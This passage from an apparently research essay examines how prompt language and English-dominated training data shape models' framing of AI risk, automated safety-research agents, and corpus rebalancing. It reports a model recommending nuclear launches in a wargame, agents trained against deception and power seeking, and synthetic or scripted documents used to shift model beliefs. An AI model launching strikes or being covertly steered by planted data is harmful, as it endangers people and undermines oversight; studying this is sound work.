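All 11 models gave more pro-China answers in Mandarin than in English, by an average of 0.84 points. In Portuguese, the average shift was only 0.12 points, and three models did not become more pro-China. Most of the Mandarin shift therefore seems specific to that language rather than an effect of switching from English. The average gap between Chinese and US developers' models was about as large as the Mandarin shift, so a US model asked in Mandarin can score close to a Chinese model asked in English.

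This method is limited as a test of default framings because a statement about Taiwan shows which side a model takes once the subject comes up, but not whether the model would have raised it. The models also had to choose from four options, none of them neutral. The team tested one model per developer, so it couldn't separate the effect of a developer's nationality from the effects of its training decisions.

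Waight and colleagues found a similar effect in two audits of commercial models, in which Chinese prompts produced more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders than English prompts did. Their cross-national audit found more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom, though that result is only a correlation.

The effect extends to models that interpret images. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) tested nine models on politically sensitive subjects such as the 1989 protests and Xinjiang. Answers advanced the Chinese government's account in 15.98% of trials with Chinese prompts and 5.85% with English ones. Switching from English to Chinese prompts raised the rate from 7.1% to 18.7% for Chinese developers' models and from 1.6% to 6.4% for the others.

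Even in Chinese, most answers were not state-aligned, so the study found a language-dependent tendency rather than a default. Across both languages, models gave state-aligned answers more often when the researchers named a subject in text (36.5% of trials) than when they showed a picture of it (9.8%).

Chinese regulation could also explain why Chinese developers' models differ from American ones. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes rules that require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. However, these rules don't readily explain why American models also shift in Mandarin.

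### The language a model reasons in

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and may do so in a different language from the prompt. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether this matters. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. In the version where the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to launch in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs.

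Touchent then told the same model which language to reason in. The table shows how often it launched, with 30 runs for each combination.

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

Changing the reasoning language had a much larger effect than changing the prompt language. The instruction itself also mattered, since telling the model to reason in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%. When reasoning in Japanese, the model often mentioned moral harm and the number of lives at stake, neither of which appeared in the prompt.

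Five of the nine models showed no clear effect of language, and most of those five launched almost every time. Touchent's suggestion that Japanese text carries the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki into the model can't be the whole explanation, because French prompts also reduced Claude Sonnet's launch rate to zero in the same scenario. In French, its main stated reason for not launching was that the attack would be disproportionate.

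The experiment shows how an audit of a model's framing of AI risk could find a single default when the default actually depends on language. A model might have absorbed a distinct view from Swahili text but reason in English whenever someone writes to it in Swahili. Its Swahili answers would then match its English ones and never include the distinct view.

### Why the results differ

The effect of language seems to depend more on a question's subject than on its format. Haslett and colleagues used fixed options and found little effect on views about divorce or corporal punishment. Guey and colleagues also used fixed options, but found large effects on views about Taiwan and trade.

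Open questions can produce differences too. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Each model then rated how favourable its own descriptions were. The ratings varied with the prompt language and the developer's region. Results in English, French and Spanish were strongly correlated, while Chinese prompts produced relatively favourable descriptions of figures who support China. An audit limited to Western languages could easily miss a default framing that depends on the prompt language.

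AI risk partly resembles both kinds of subject. The danger of losing control of an AI system isn't tied to a particular country, so models may describe it in similar terms in every language. Remedies involve laws, regulators and employers, and Wang and Suresh's results suggest that models prompted in Chinese would refer to Chinese ones. The most likely outcome may be that models lead with the same danger in every language but recommend different remedies. This is an inference from related subjects, and a direct test could show that it is wrong.

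A default framing that changes with the prompt's language might still not match what speakers of that language think. In *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models predict how Chinese survey respondents would answer. Switching the prompts from English to Chinese did not consistently make the predictions more accurate. A Swahili answer could therefore differ from the English one without better representing opinion in Kenya or Tanzania.

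### An audit with open questions

There appears to be no published audit of how models answer open questions about AI risk in several languages. A first step would be to translate Kauk's prompt and test, for about $35 per language, whether the 10% estimate and the choice of loss of control stay the same in Chinese, Hindi or Swahili. But every translation would still put extinction first, so this test could not reveal a default framing.

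Open questions are practical in this many languages. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) put general requests for advice to models in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese, and found that the answers drew on different cultural information. An audit of AI risk could use four questions:

- How will AI change people's lives over the next ten years?
- What is the most serious danger from AI?
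- Who should prevent harm from AI, and how?
- How would you explain the risks of AI to a class of 15-year-olds?

The question about people's lives mentions no danger, so it tests whether a model brings one up. None of the questions uses the word "safety", which avoids the double meaning of the Chinese *anquan*.

Researchers would ask these questions in English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili. Three translators per language would work separately on each question, and English would also have three wordings. If the answers varied as much between two Swahili translations as between Swahili and English, wording would explain the differences better than language would.

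The audit could cover 12 models, two from each of three US and three Chinese developers. Each model would answer every wording five times, because Kauk found that averaging five runs raised the reliability of an estimate from 0.54 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect. This gives 12 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 3,600 answers, or 720 in each language. Wang and Suresh's main annotator coded 2,520 answers alone, so a team could manage 3,600.

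Two native speakers of each language would code the answers without knowing which model wrote them. For Spanish and Swahili, the two speakers should come from different countries. They would record the first danger in each answer, its cause, who is responsible, the remedy, and whether the answer acknowledges that other people would start with a different danger.

Checking for specific items like these is safer than asking whether an answer seems "Western" or "Chinese". In Yang and colleagues' study, three human experts agreed closely on whether a model had refused to answer (0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but only weakly on whether it had adopted the government's framing (0.39). The AI judge that supplied the study's main figures missed more than half of the answers that most of the experts had flagged. A single topic is also a poor marker of a framing. According to *Promising Topics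 for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), US and Chinese documents both stress the importance of understanding how AI models reach their outputs, though the Chinese ones tend to describe this as an inherent problem with AI.

The teams might also have different coding habits. To measure this, all ten coders could code the same 100 English answers before they start on their own languages.

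Coders should record the first danger each answer mentions rather than rely on the number of dangers, because the language of the prompt affects the length of the answer. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues, 2026) found that models' English answers were 37% shorter on average when the question was in Norwegian. A shorter answer has room for fewer dangers, even if the model's priorities are the same.

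Two smaller tests would help explain any differences. In one, researchers would ask in English for an answer in Swahili and in Swahili for an answer in English, and vary the reasoning language where a model allows it. In the other, they would ask in English but add that the user lives in Kenya or China. If this changed the answer as much as switching languages did, the models would probably be inferring where the user lives from the language.

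The main measure would adapt the one that Wang and Suresh used for legal rules:

language gap = share of answers with a framing in language L − share with it in English

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model led with loss of control in 45 of its 60 English answers and 15 of its 60 Swahili answers. Its gap for Swahili would be 25% − 75% = −50 percentage points. The calculation would be the same for every model and framing.

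If language made no difference, all 12 models would shift in the same direction in only about one in 2,000 audits. That assumes the models are independent, and two models from the same developer probably aren't. If each of the six developers is counted once, the chance rises to one in 32, so adding new developers would strengthen the test more than adding models from the same developers.

| Measure | Single default | Language-conditioned default |
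|---|---|---|
| First danger in the answer | The same in all five languages | Changes with the language, in US and Chinese models alike |
| Variation between languages | No larger than between translations of one question | Clearly larger than between translations |
| English question, Swahili reasoning | Same framing as with English reasoning | Moves towards the framing of Swahili answers |
| Remedies | The same kinds of institution in every language | Institutions from countries that speak the language |

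A single default framing would support the complaint about Bay Area dominance only if the answers put loss of control first, offered technical alignment as a main remedy and rarely acknowledged other starting points. If models instead led with job losses or misinformation in all five languages, they would have a uniform view, but the complaint would be wrong.

The audit could also contradict both hypotheses. If Chinese models raised information security first in every language and US models raised loss of control first, the developer would matter more than the language of the prompt. Researchers would then need to look at how each company selects its data and trains its assistant.

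## AI systems that do safety research

AI agents can now run alignment experiments from literature search to finished result. A narrow default framing could influence which problem an agent picks, which papers it finds, which methods it tries and how it judges proposals. Two studies from August 2026 tested parts of this process, but neither reports results by language, so the idea that research agents carry the English imbalance forward is an inference.

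### Who chooses the problem

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix in small open models, including deception, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). The researchers picked widely studied failures that a deployed model might plausibly show, so the agents never had to decide what counts as a safety problem. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also chose the problem for their agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asking them to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

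The agents improved their methods by raising scores on public tests, so they had no score to raise for a harm without a test. This favours harms that are already well studied, and most safety datasets are only in English. Some tests also reflect particular places. One test of social bias draws on an American hiring experiment that compared names such as Emily and Lakisha, and the final privacy test uses the EU's data protection law. An agent could score well on both without reducing caste bias in a model's Hindi answers.

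The checks for side effects have a similar gap. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. But they didn't test instructions about which language to answer in, because checking those needed extra software, so a method that made a model worse at Swahili could have passed.

These choices may soon affect the models people use. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on the same ten failures in an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on an audit of the model's behaviour, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. If developers come to rely on such agents, assistant training could also omit harms that are not on the list.

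*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to letting a model choose the problem, because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the research proposals. But the study started from 93 proposals that staff at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. These covered methods for keeping AI systems safe in adversarial conditions, deliberately misaligned models built for study, and the supervision of systems more capable than people. The model worked out what questions might have led to these proposals, the researchers added some of their own, and the model then wrote new proposals in response to the questions.

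The selection process also favoured proposals that resembled the originals:

quality score of proposal p = max similarity(a, p), over all 93 original proposals a

A language model rated each similarity on a scale from 1 (a different area of AI safety) to 5 (the same proposal). One of Orembo's examples of a deployment risk is credit-scoring software that excludes informal workers. A plan to study this would probably have scored 1. Baig and colleagues judged that this selection improved the proposals but made them less novel. They also selected for variety, but only among answers to questions that came mostly from one programme.

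### Finding and citing papers

In Chen and colleagues' study, four "librarian" agents first searched the web and wrote a shared literature survey, which five research agents read and could add to. Each proposed method had to cite at least five works. Chen and colleagues do not break these sources down by language.

An agent doing this kind of research may miss little by reading only English, because Chinese researchers already publish much of their technical work in English. It would probably miss more if it studied regulation, working conditions or public attitudes, where more of the writing is in local languages.

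The main argument against the worry is that agents read many languages and can search beyond their training data. In *CocoonBench*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 200 questions that required clues from at least two languages other than English and Chinese. One question led to a town through a church named only in French and a person named only in Serbian. Claude Opus 4.8, which Chen and colleagues used for their agents, answered 69.7% of the questions correctly, the most of the ten models tested. The weakest model answered 33.8% correctly.

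Only 5.8% of the errors that Zeng and colleagues could classify came from the agent staying in English or the language of the question. In 22.2% the agent switched to the wrong language, and in 37.8% it used only some of the languages it needed. The agent could not answer these questions properly without finding the missing clues. But a literature review can look complete with English papers alone, so an agent writing one has less reason to keep looking.

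In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested separately how well models find evidence and how well they read it. They kept 830 questions in English but translated the supporting documents so that they covered 12 languages, including Chinese, German, Swahili and Zulu. The table shows the share of correct answers for each model using the same search tool, and for one of the models when it received the documents directly.

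| | Original English documents | Documents spread across 12 languages | One language for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, searching | 64.7% | 48.8% | 42.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, searching | 38.1% | 14.6% | 15.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, given the documents | 94.7% | 89.5% | 85.3% |

Search was the larger problem, since GPT-OSS-120B could use most of the translated evidence once it had it. Language also affected citation: DeepSeek-V4-Pro cited 61% of the supporting documents when they were in English and about half when they were not. An agent's ability to read Swahili is therefore weak evidence that it will cite Swahili work.

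Evidence of bias by country is mixed. *Who Gets Recommended?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude and the Chinese model GLM for important papers and scholars in four areas of computing, and found no sign that the models favoured scholars from developed countries. But these models are old, and at most a fifth of the papers each one recommended passed the accuracy check. The comparison lists also relied partly on citation counts, so if citations already favour rich countries, the study can only show that the models added no further bias.

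*Remembering Unequally* (2025) tested what models recall about researchers without searching, and found that they reconstructed co-author lists better for highly cited researchers. For DeepSeek R1, this advantage was consistent in North America and Europe but almost disappeared in sub-Saharan Africa. This may be because the model remembered few researchers there, however often they were cited.

Access to sources can matter as much as language. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), five AI tools searched for 102 known articles. None found more than half without a university's journal subscriptions, but two coding agents found far more with them. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) reports that AI-written reviews tend to miss books, book chapters and older work, and that in some scanned papers only the title is machine-readable. An agent that reads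 Chinese perfectly could still miss a Chinese monograph for any of these reasons.

Research on the search tools also has a language gap. *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how people use language models to find papers, covered only publications in English.

### How quickly the methods converge

Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 1,601 methods, but most methods for any one failure were similar. 98% of those for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for power seeking used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers attribute this similarity to the dominant literature on each failure. The set-up probably contributed too, because each method had only about 30 minutes on one processor and the agents could copy code from a shared leaderboard.

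Giving the agents more varied starting points had little lasting effect. For jailbreaks, the researchers compared teams whose five agents began with five different human ideas and teams whose agents all began with the same one. They sorted the methods into eight families and measured variety with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of recent methods that belong to family i. H is 0 if every method comes from one family and 3 if all eight are equally common. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9, equivalent to using between three and four families equally, and teams with one idea started at 1.5. The difference vanished within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs both groups were near 0.4, or little more than one family. If the same happened with an idea from a Chinese paper, adding the paper to the reading list would not keep the idea in use for long.

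The agents' ideas were not clearly narrower than people's, though. Claude models with web search rated the novelty of the agents' best methods at 39 out of 100 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, while human ideas scored 36 and 41. When the researchers allowed only methods that a model judged surprising, the agents' scores rose to 64 and 66. The resulting method for power seeking was much safer in a behavioural audit, but the one for sycophancy was less safe. The ratings depend on what the judging model finds, so a method published only in Chinese could look new.

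Convergence also did not hurt performance on the chosen tests. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which experienced researchers submitted ideas, although the researchers could not revise theirs after seeing results. A narrow search is a bigger problem when the tests don't measure something people care about.

Using models from several companies may not restore variety. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that different companies' models responded to creative briefs with similar ideas, which leaned strongly towards digital technology. Varying the prompts made individual ideas more novel but did not remove the overall similarity. Kauk's audit found that deployed models also tend to agree about AI risk. Research agents can still differ in some respects. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes such agents as "methodologically diverse".

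This sameness may come from post-training, the stage that includes assistant training, rather than from English text. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that post-training is the cause they identify most consistently. If so, a more multilingual corpus might do little to widen the range of an agent's ideas.

### Whose judgement sets the standard

An agent that generates hundreds of ideas needs a way to choose among them. TASTE measures how often a model prefers the same safety proposal as an experienced researcher. The ten researchers came from MATS, a fellowship for AI safety research, and Constellation, a research centre. They were based in the UK and the US and had six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Constellation is in the Bay Area, as are Anthropic and Redwood Research, which supplied many of the original proposals.

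Baig and colleagues told the raters to grade proposals as if they were mentors in Anthropic's fellowship programme seeking research that "makes Transformative AI go well". For each question, four people rated the proposals independently, discussed them in pairs and then revised their scores. They had about ten minutes per proposal in total.

The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. Each pair's label, which marks the preferred proposal, comes from one person who was highly confident and whose scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points out of five. One researcher set 38 of the 92 labels, and that researcher and two others together set 79. Other raters' scores agreed with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. Before discussion and filtering, raters from two closely connected organisations agreed only 53% of the time, about what chance would give.

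Models did worse. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that models have already absorbed the Bay Area's taste in research. But the test covers fine distinctions among proposals of broadly the same kind, and a model could fail to make those distinctions and still rank every one of the proposals above a study of data labellers.

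The risk may grow as models improve. Baig and colleagues suggest using TASTE to evaluate methods for training better research judgement, but caution that their raters may not represent other safety researchers. A developer that selected models by their TASTE score would favor models that agree with a handful of people. When the team showed models examples of past ratings, the models often relied on which techniques particular researchers liked instead of judging the proposals on their merits.

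Citations offer a standard that does not depend on a panel. *TastyBench* ranks papers by citation velocity, the rate at which they gain citations:

V(t) = dC/dt

where C is the total number of citations at time t. This avoids one group's opinions but rewards work that other researchers can easily find and reuse. A Chinese-language paper on labour law might change policy and still score low.

Better checks on each experiment would not correct a poor choice of research question. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. A LessWrong comment on the paper compares this to aviation accidents in which aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots worked as specified. Specialists in human behaviour, from outside engineering, had to point out that pilots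 were misunderstanding the automation. Researchers who start from other harms could play a similar role in AI safety, if their work reaches the AI agents or the people who direct them.

### What would show that agents search more widely

None of these studies tested a safety research agent by language. A direct test could start with two sets of relevant safety papers, one in English and one in Chinese without English abstracts. Researchers would match the papers by subject and date and make sure that all were free online, so that subscriptions could not explain the results. Agents would then write literature reviews without knowing about the sets:

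citation gap = share of the English set cited − share of the Chinese set cited

Suppose an agent cited 30 of 50 English papers (60%) and 10 of 50 Chinese ones (20%), a gap of 40 percentage points. Its search logs would show whether it never found the other Chinese papers or opened them and left them out. The instructions in *MARS* (2026) tell a search agent that another language's Wikipedia may have better evidence. Running the test with and without such an instruction would help distinguish a lack of ability from a habit of searching in English.

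Researchers could run the same agents again with non-English pages blocked and compare the proposals, since citations alone would not prove that reading those pages mattered. They would need many runs, because Chen and colleagues found that results could vary more between repeats of one set-up than between the set-ups they were comparing. To study how agents choose problems, researchers could give them a budget but no list of failures and ask in several languages what to study.

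Researchers could test a model's judgement by showing it pairs of proposals that differ only in the language or country studied. A lower score for a proposal about Swahili would not always be unfair. According to *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026), peer reviewers can validly ask for results in other languages if a paper claims to apply generally, but marking down a paper because it is explicitly about one language is a sign of bias. By this rule, a model would be reproducing the imbalance towards English if it penalised a Swahili-only proposal for its narrow scope but accepted an English-only proposal that claimed to cover all language models.

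## Ways to correct the imbalance and what trials of them show

Volunteers can help address the imbalance by pointing crawlers to more sites, developers by changing what they train models on, funders by paying for new writing or translations, and users by asking their questions differently. Most trials of these measures tested language skill, or opinions on subjects other than AI, so they provide only indirect evidence of how the measures would affect a model's default framing of AI risk.

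### Giving the crawler more places to start

Common Crawl launched its Web Languages Project because its statistics showed a bias towards English. The project lets speakers of other languages suggest web addresses for the crawler to start from. According to Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025), 67 people had made 266 contributions by September 2025, adding over 4,700 addresses. That month's crawl held 2.39 billion pages, or about 500,000 for every address added.

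The ratio understates the project's size, because a seed is only a starting point. The homepage of one Kenyan newspaper could lead the crawler to thousands of articles. But the crawler might have found some of the donated sites anyway. The 2025 update counts addresses and doesn't estimate how many extra pages they led to.

Native speakers also have to check the suggestions, and in September 2025 files for 42 languages were waiting for review. Common Crawl's detector could not recognise seven of those languages. The crawler may now fetch more pages in Chokwe, a language of Angola and its neighbours, but the archive will not label them as Chokwe.

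Researchers at the Qatar Computing Research Institute made a much larger donation in 2026, a list of 30,000 Arabic domains. Common Crawl's *Turning 30,000 Arabic Domains Into a Better Crawl* (2026) reports that ten native speakers had each rated 3,000 of the domains, reading a sample of 20 articles from each one, and that GPT-4o had also rated sampled pages. Common Crawl dropped the domains that people had rated as low quality or worse, those that GPT-4o rejected, and those that no longer had any Arabic, which left 18,200. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports a crawl of 33.1 million registered domains, about 1,800 for each one left on the Arabic list.

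The researchers in Qatar had taken their domains from 80 older Common Crawl archives, so the crawler had found all of them before. But only 46% of the domains that passed the quality checks appeared in the three latest crawls, so the donation may help mainly by sending the crawler back to sites that recent crawls had missed. Common Crawl expects the amount of Arabic in its archive to grow, but in July 2026 it was too early to measure this.

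Neither effort selects sites by subject. Common Crawl sorted the Arabic domains into eight categories, such as commerce, news and religion, and put 49% of them under "Other". None of the categories covers technology, so they can't be used to estimate how much writing on AI the domains will add. The quality check could also remove useful sites. GPT-4o rejected 28.9% of the domains that people had rated medium quality, more than the 23.4% it rejected among those rated low.

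Speakers of a language could add sites with safety writing to the seed list. A few dozen addresses of research institutes, unions and campaign groups might let the crawler reach most of a small language's safety writing. The project asks for sites in languages other than English, though, so a Nairobi labour group's English-language site might not qualify.

### Changing the mix of languages

Developers can change the mix much faster than volunteers can, because they decide how often to draw on each language. The usual method raises the size of each language to a power:

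share of language i = nᵢ^α ÷ Σ nₖ^α

Here nᵢ is the number of tokens in language i, and the sum runs over all languages. Every language keeps its natural share if α is 1, and all languages get equal shares if α is 0. Values in between reduce the shares of large languages and increase those of small ones. Some papers write the exponent as 1/τ and call τ the temperature.

Suppose that a corpus is 90% English, 8% Chinese and 2% Swahili, and that α is 0.5, which means taking square roots. The square roots of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 are 0.949, 0.283 and 0.141, and they add up to 1.373. Dividing each by the total gives the new shares:

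| | Natural share | Share with α = 0.5 | Equal shares, with at most four passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 69% | 60% |
| Chinese | 8% | 21% | 32% |
| Swahili | 2% | 10% | 8% |

If the model trains on as many tokens as the corpus contains, supplying the extra Swahili means using the Swahili text about five times and leaving out almost a quarter of the English. *UniMax* (2023) proposes dividing the training budget equally among the languages, but limiting how many times any language's text may appear. The last column applies this rule with a limit of four. Swahili and Chinese both reach the limit, and English gets the rest of the budget.

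According to *How Robust is Neural Machine Translation to Language Imbalance* (2022), developers of multilingual models have usually set the exponent between about 0.2 and 0.7. A value close to 1 changes the language shares very little. For example, *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) describes a corpus in eleven languages used in Southeast Asia that was 94.3% English by word count. A temperature of 1.21, which is an exponent of about 0.83, lowered the English share to 89.7%. The researchers chose that temperature to match the English share in Llama 2.

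Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) ran the most useful trial of different mixtures in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models of 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages, including Chinese and Swahili, and varied the share of English. In one set of runs, they kept the total at 100 billion tokens and varied English from 0% to 100%, so each English token replaced one in another language. In the other set, every model got 90 billion non-English tokens, and English was added on top. They mainly measured validation loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

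| | Total fixed at 100 billion tokens | Non-English text fixed at 90 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English share | 0% to 100% | Up to 60% |
| Effect on English | Loss fell and test scores rose as the share grew | Test scores rose as the share grew |
| Loss in other languages | Steady up to about 40% English, then worse | Almost unchanged |
| Test scores in other languages | No decline | Almost unchanged |

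With English at 40%, the other 29 languages shared 60 billion tokens, and the models predicted text in those languages about as well as when they had all 100 billion. Performance depended on having enough text in each language, regardless of English's share. The flat test scores are weaker evidence than the loss, since models this small may score too low on such tests for a decline to show.

English text can help smaller languages. When Foroutan and colleagues trained models on a group of Slavic languages, loss was lowest when English and Russian together were the dominant languages. The order in which languages were introduced made no lasting difference, as models that began with English alone ended with about the same loss in most other languages as models trained on all the languages from the start.

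Flattening the mix too far hurt performance. In another experiment with the larger model, English stayed at 40% and the other languages shared the remaining 60 billion tokens, either in their natural proportions or flattened with an exponent of about 0.3. With 25 languages, the flatter mix lowered the average English test score from 50.1% to 43.2%. Foroutan and colleagues think the score fell because German and French, which help a model with English, lost text to less closely related languages. That may be right, but it doesn't fully explain the drop, because the two models predicted English text equally well. Under the flatter mix, going from 25 to 400 languages also raised the loss in languages other than English, probably because the mix repeated a lot of noisy text. The team recommends spending money on more and cleaner text in small languages before spending it on rebalancing.

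A developer whose corpus is 90% English could therefore add much more text in other languages without making the model worse at English, provided the amount of English stayed the same. But the models tested were small and had no assistant training, and the tests measured skills such as reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning. They did not cover what a model outputs about the dangers of AI without being asked.

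### More Chinese text brings more of everything

Quadrupling the Chinese text in a training mixture quadruples its recipes, football reports and product listings as well as its safety essays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus has 300 billion Chinese tokens, including 15 million about AI safety, and 400 million tokens of English safety writing. Quadrupling all the Chinese text would give 60 million tokens of Chinese safety writing and raise its share of the safety writing in the two languages from 3.6% to 13%.

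It also requires a great deal of extra training. The developer has added 900 billion tokens, of which 45 million are about AI safety. Repeating only the safety texts, so that the model sees each one four times, would have the same effect on that subject with one 20,000th of the extra training.

Neither method changes the proportions within Chinese safety writing. If the corpus has ten summaries of Dario Amodei's essay for each article like Su and Jia's on the nuclear analogy, that ratio will stay the same after the increase. A developer who wants other viewpoints has to choose texts by their arguments, not just by their language.

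### Repeating the texts that already exist

The most direct way to correct the imbalance is to upsample original safety writing, which means repeating it in the training data. Controlled experiments support the general method. Tice and colleagues changed their models' behavior with synthetic documents that made up about 1% of tokens. Waight and colleagues shifted a model's descriptions of China with at most 3.3 million tokens of scripted news. The Chinese example has 15 million tokens, more than four times as many as the scripted news, so a late stage of training might need few repeats or none.

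*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that each further repeat of a scarce kind of text brings a smaller gain. Models tolerate far more repetition when the scarce text is mixed with plenty of other material than when they train on it alone, and larger models get more out of a small amount. The paper's formula predicts the best mixture from the amount of scarce text and the computing budget, without a series of trial runs.

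Even heavy repetition would probably fail for Swahili. In the earlier illustrative estimate, Swahili had 20,000 tokens of safety writing, or about ten essays. Matching the 15 million Chinese tokens would require showing the model each essay 750 times. The model might memorize the essays without learning what Swahili speakers in general think about AI.

Developers also have to find non-English AI safety texts before they can use them. This takes people who read each language, because keyword searches also return texts about security, and quality classifiers don't measure a page's viewpoint.

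### Translating into English

Translating Swahili or Chinese safety writing into English may help English-speaking users more than adding the originals would, though it lowers the share of non-English text in a corpus. Gaber and colleagues found that facts learned in one language barely helped small models in another, so an English translation of a Swahili essay is more likely than the original to affect answers in English. Translation does little for people who ask in Swahili, who would still need the original in the training data.

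Most of the organised translation into English concerns official or expert Chinese documents. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* lists five that CSET, a centre at Georgetown University, had translated by December 2025. A technical document on basic safety requirements took five weeks to appear in English, while draft standards on data labelling and on training data each took about 19 months. China had completed final versions of both standards in April 2025, but CSET could find only the drafts in full. A model trained on the translations of those drafts therefore learns about rules that have since changed.

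Other projects choose different kinds of text. CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI*, from a Washington think tank, presents four translated analyses with comments by outside specialists. One specialist, Rogier Creemers of Leiden University, describes the analyses as typical of Chinese experts close to the state, who study a technology, list its benefits and risks, and recommend policies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* announced a website with translated writing on AI risk by Zeng Yi and other leading Chinese thinkers. zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy* indexes 40 official documents from 2017 to 2026 and summarizes in English any that lack a translation.

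These collections give English readers and language models a better account of Chinese policy than they would otherwise have. They favour officials and prominent experts because foreign analysts want to follow them, and a worker's testimony on a Chinese forum is much less likely to be translated.

### Translating English work outward

Much more money seems to have gone to translation in the opposite direction, out of English. By March 2024, the American funder Open Philanthropy had recommended $1,545,047 for translating material on existential risk, effective altruism and related subjects. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members see loss of control over AI as a leading danger. The grants covered 14 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Spanish, but not Chinese or any African language other than Arabic.

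About $950,000 of this went to around 40 grants for people who mostly worked part-time on one language, an average of nearly $24,000 each. Open Philanthropy ended that scheme in November 2023 because its staff had too little time to run it, and invited larger projects instead. *EA content in French* reports that one grant paid for professional translations of 16 articles, about 67,000 words in all, which French volunteers then reviewed.

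Machine translation has made it far cheaper to produce AI safety writing in other languages. *Translating Everything with LLMs*, a LessWrong post, describes an experiment, costing roughly $45 in total, that used Claude Sonnet 4 to translate "Keep the Future Human", an English essay on AI risk, into 17 languages. Friends of the author found the Polish version quite readable, the French accurate but soulless, and the Greek correct but unlike anything a Greek person would write. Some chapters were cut off because certain languages needed more tokens than the author had allowed. Newer models would probably do better on style.

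Translating "alignment" caused a deeper problem. In Polish, Claude used *wyrównanie*, which refers to levelling a surface or settling an account. Polish effective altruists had debated the term and chosen a word for making something suitable for a purpose. A government document used a word that means bringing up a child, and Polish Wikipedia uses one closer to "compliance". Each word suggests a different idea of what has gone wrong and who should fix it, so the translator's choice helps frame the problem.

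| Project | Direction | Output |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Chinese to English | Five standards documents |
| CSIS | Chinese to English | Four assessments of AI risk, with comments |
| zh-ai-community | Chinese to English | Index of 40 official documents, with summaries |
| Open Philanthropy grants | English to 14 languages | About $1.5 million in funding |
| *EA content in French* | English to French | 16 articles, about 67,000 words |
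| *Translating Everything with LLMs* | English to 17 languages | One long essay, for about $45 |

Translating English safety writing into another language can raise that language's share of safety writing without widening the range of viewpoints. Suppose volunteers translated 67,000 words of Californian safety essays into Swahili. Even at one token per word, the 20,000 tokens in the illustrative estimate would grow to 87,000. A count by language would show that Swahili safety writing had more than quadrupled, but 77% of it would be translated from English.

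Funders of such work are open about this aim. *Update to Open Philanthropy's Translation Program*, by a member of the funder's staff, suggests that translators think of themselves as "a miniature copy of the author". This approach suits the goal of spreading an essay's argument, but it also means the translation adds no new argument to a corpus.

There is still a case for outward translation. *Why haven't we auto-translated all AI alignment content*, another LessWrong post, points out that people who don't read English depend on local elites to decide which ideas about AI deserve attention. Readers who can study an argument can also write an original reply rejecting it in their own language. The post also proposes a forum where everyone writes in their own language and reads automatic translations of the rest. People in San Francisco could then read objections from Nairobi as easily as people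 in Nairobi could read essays from San Francisco.

### Paying for original work

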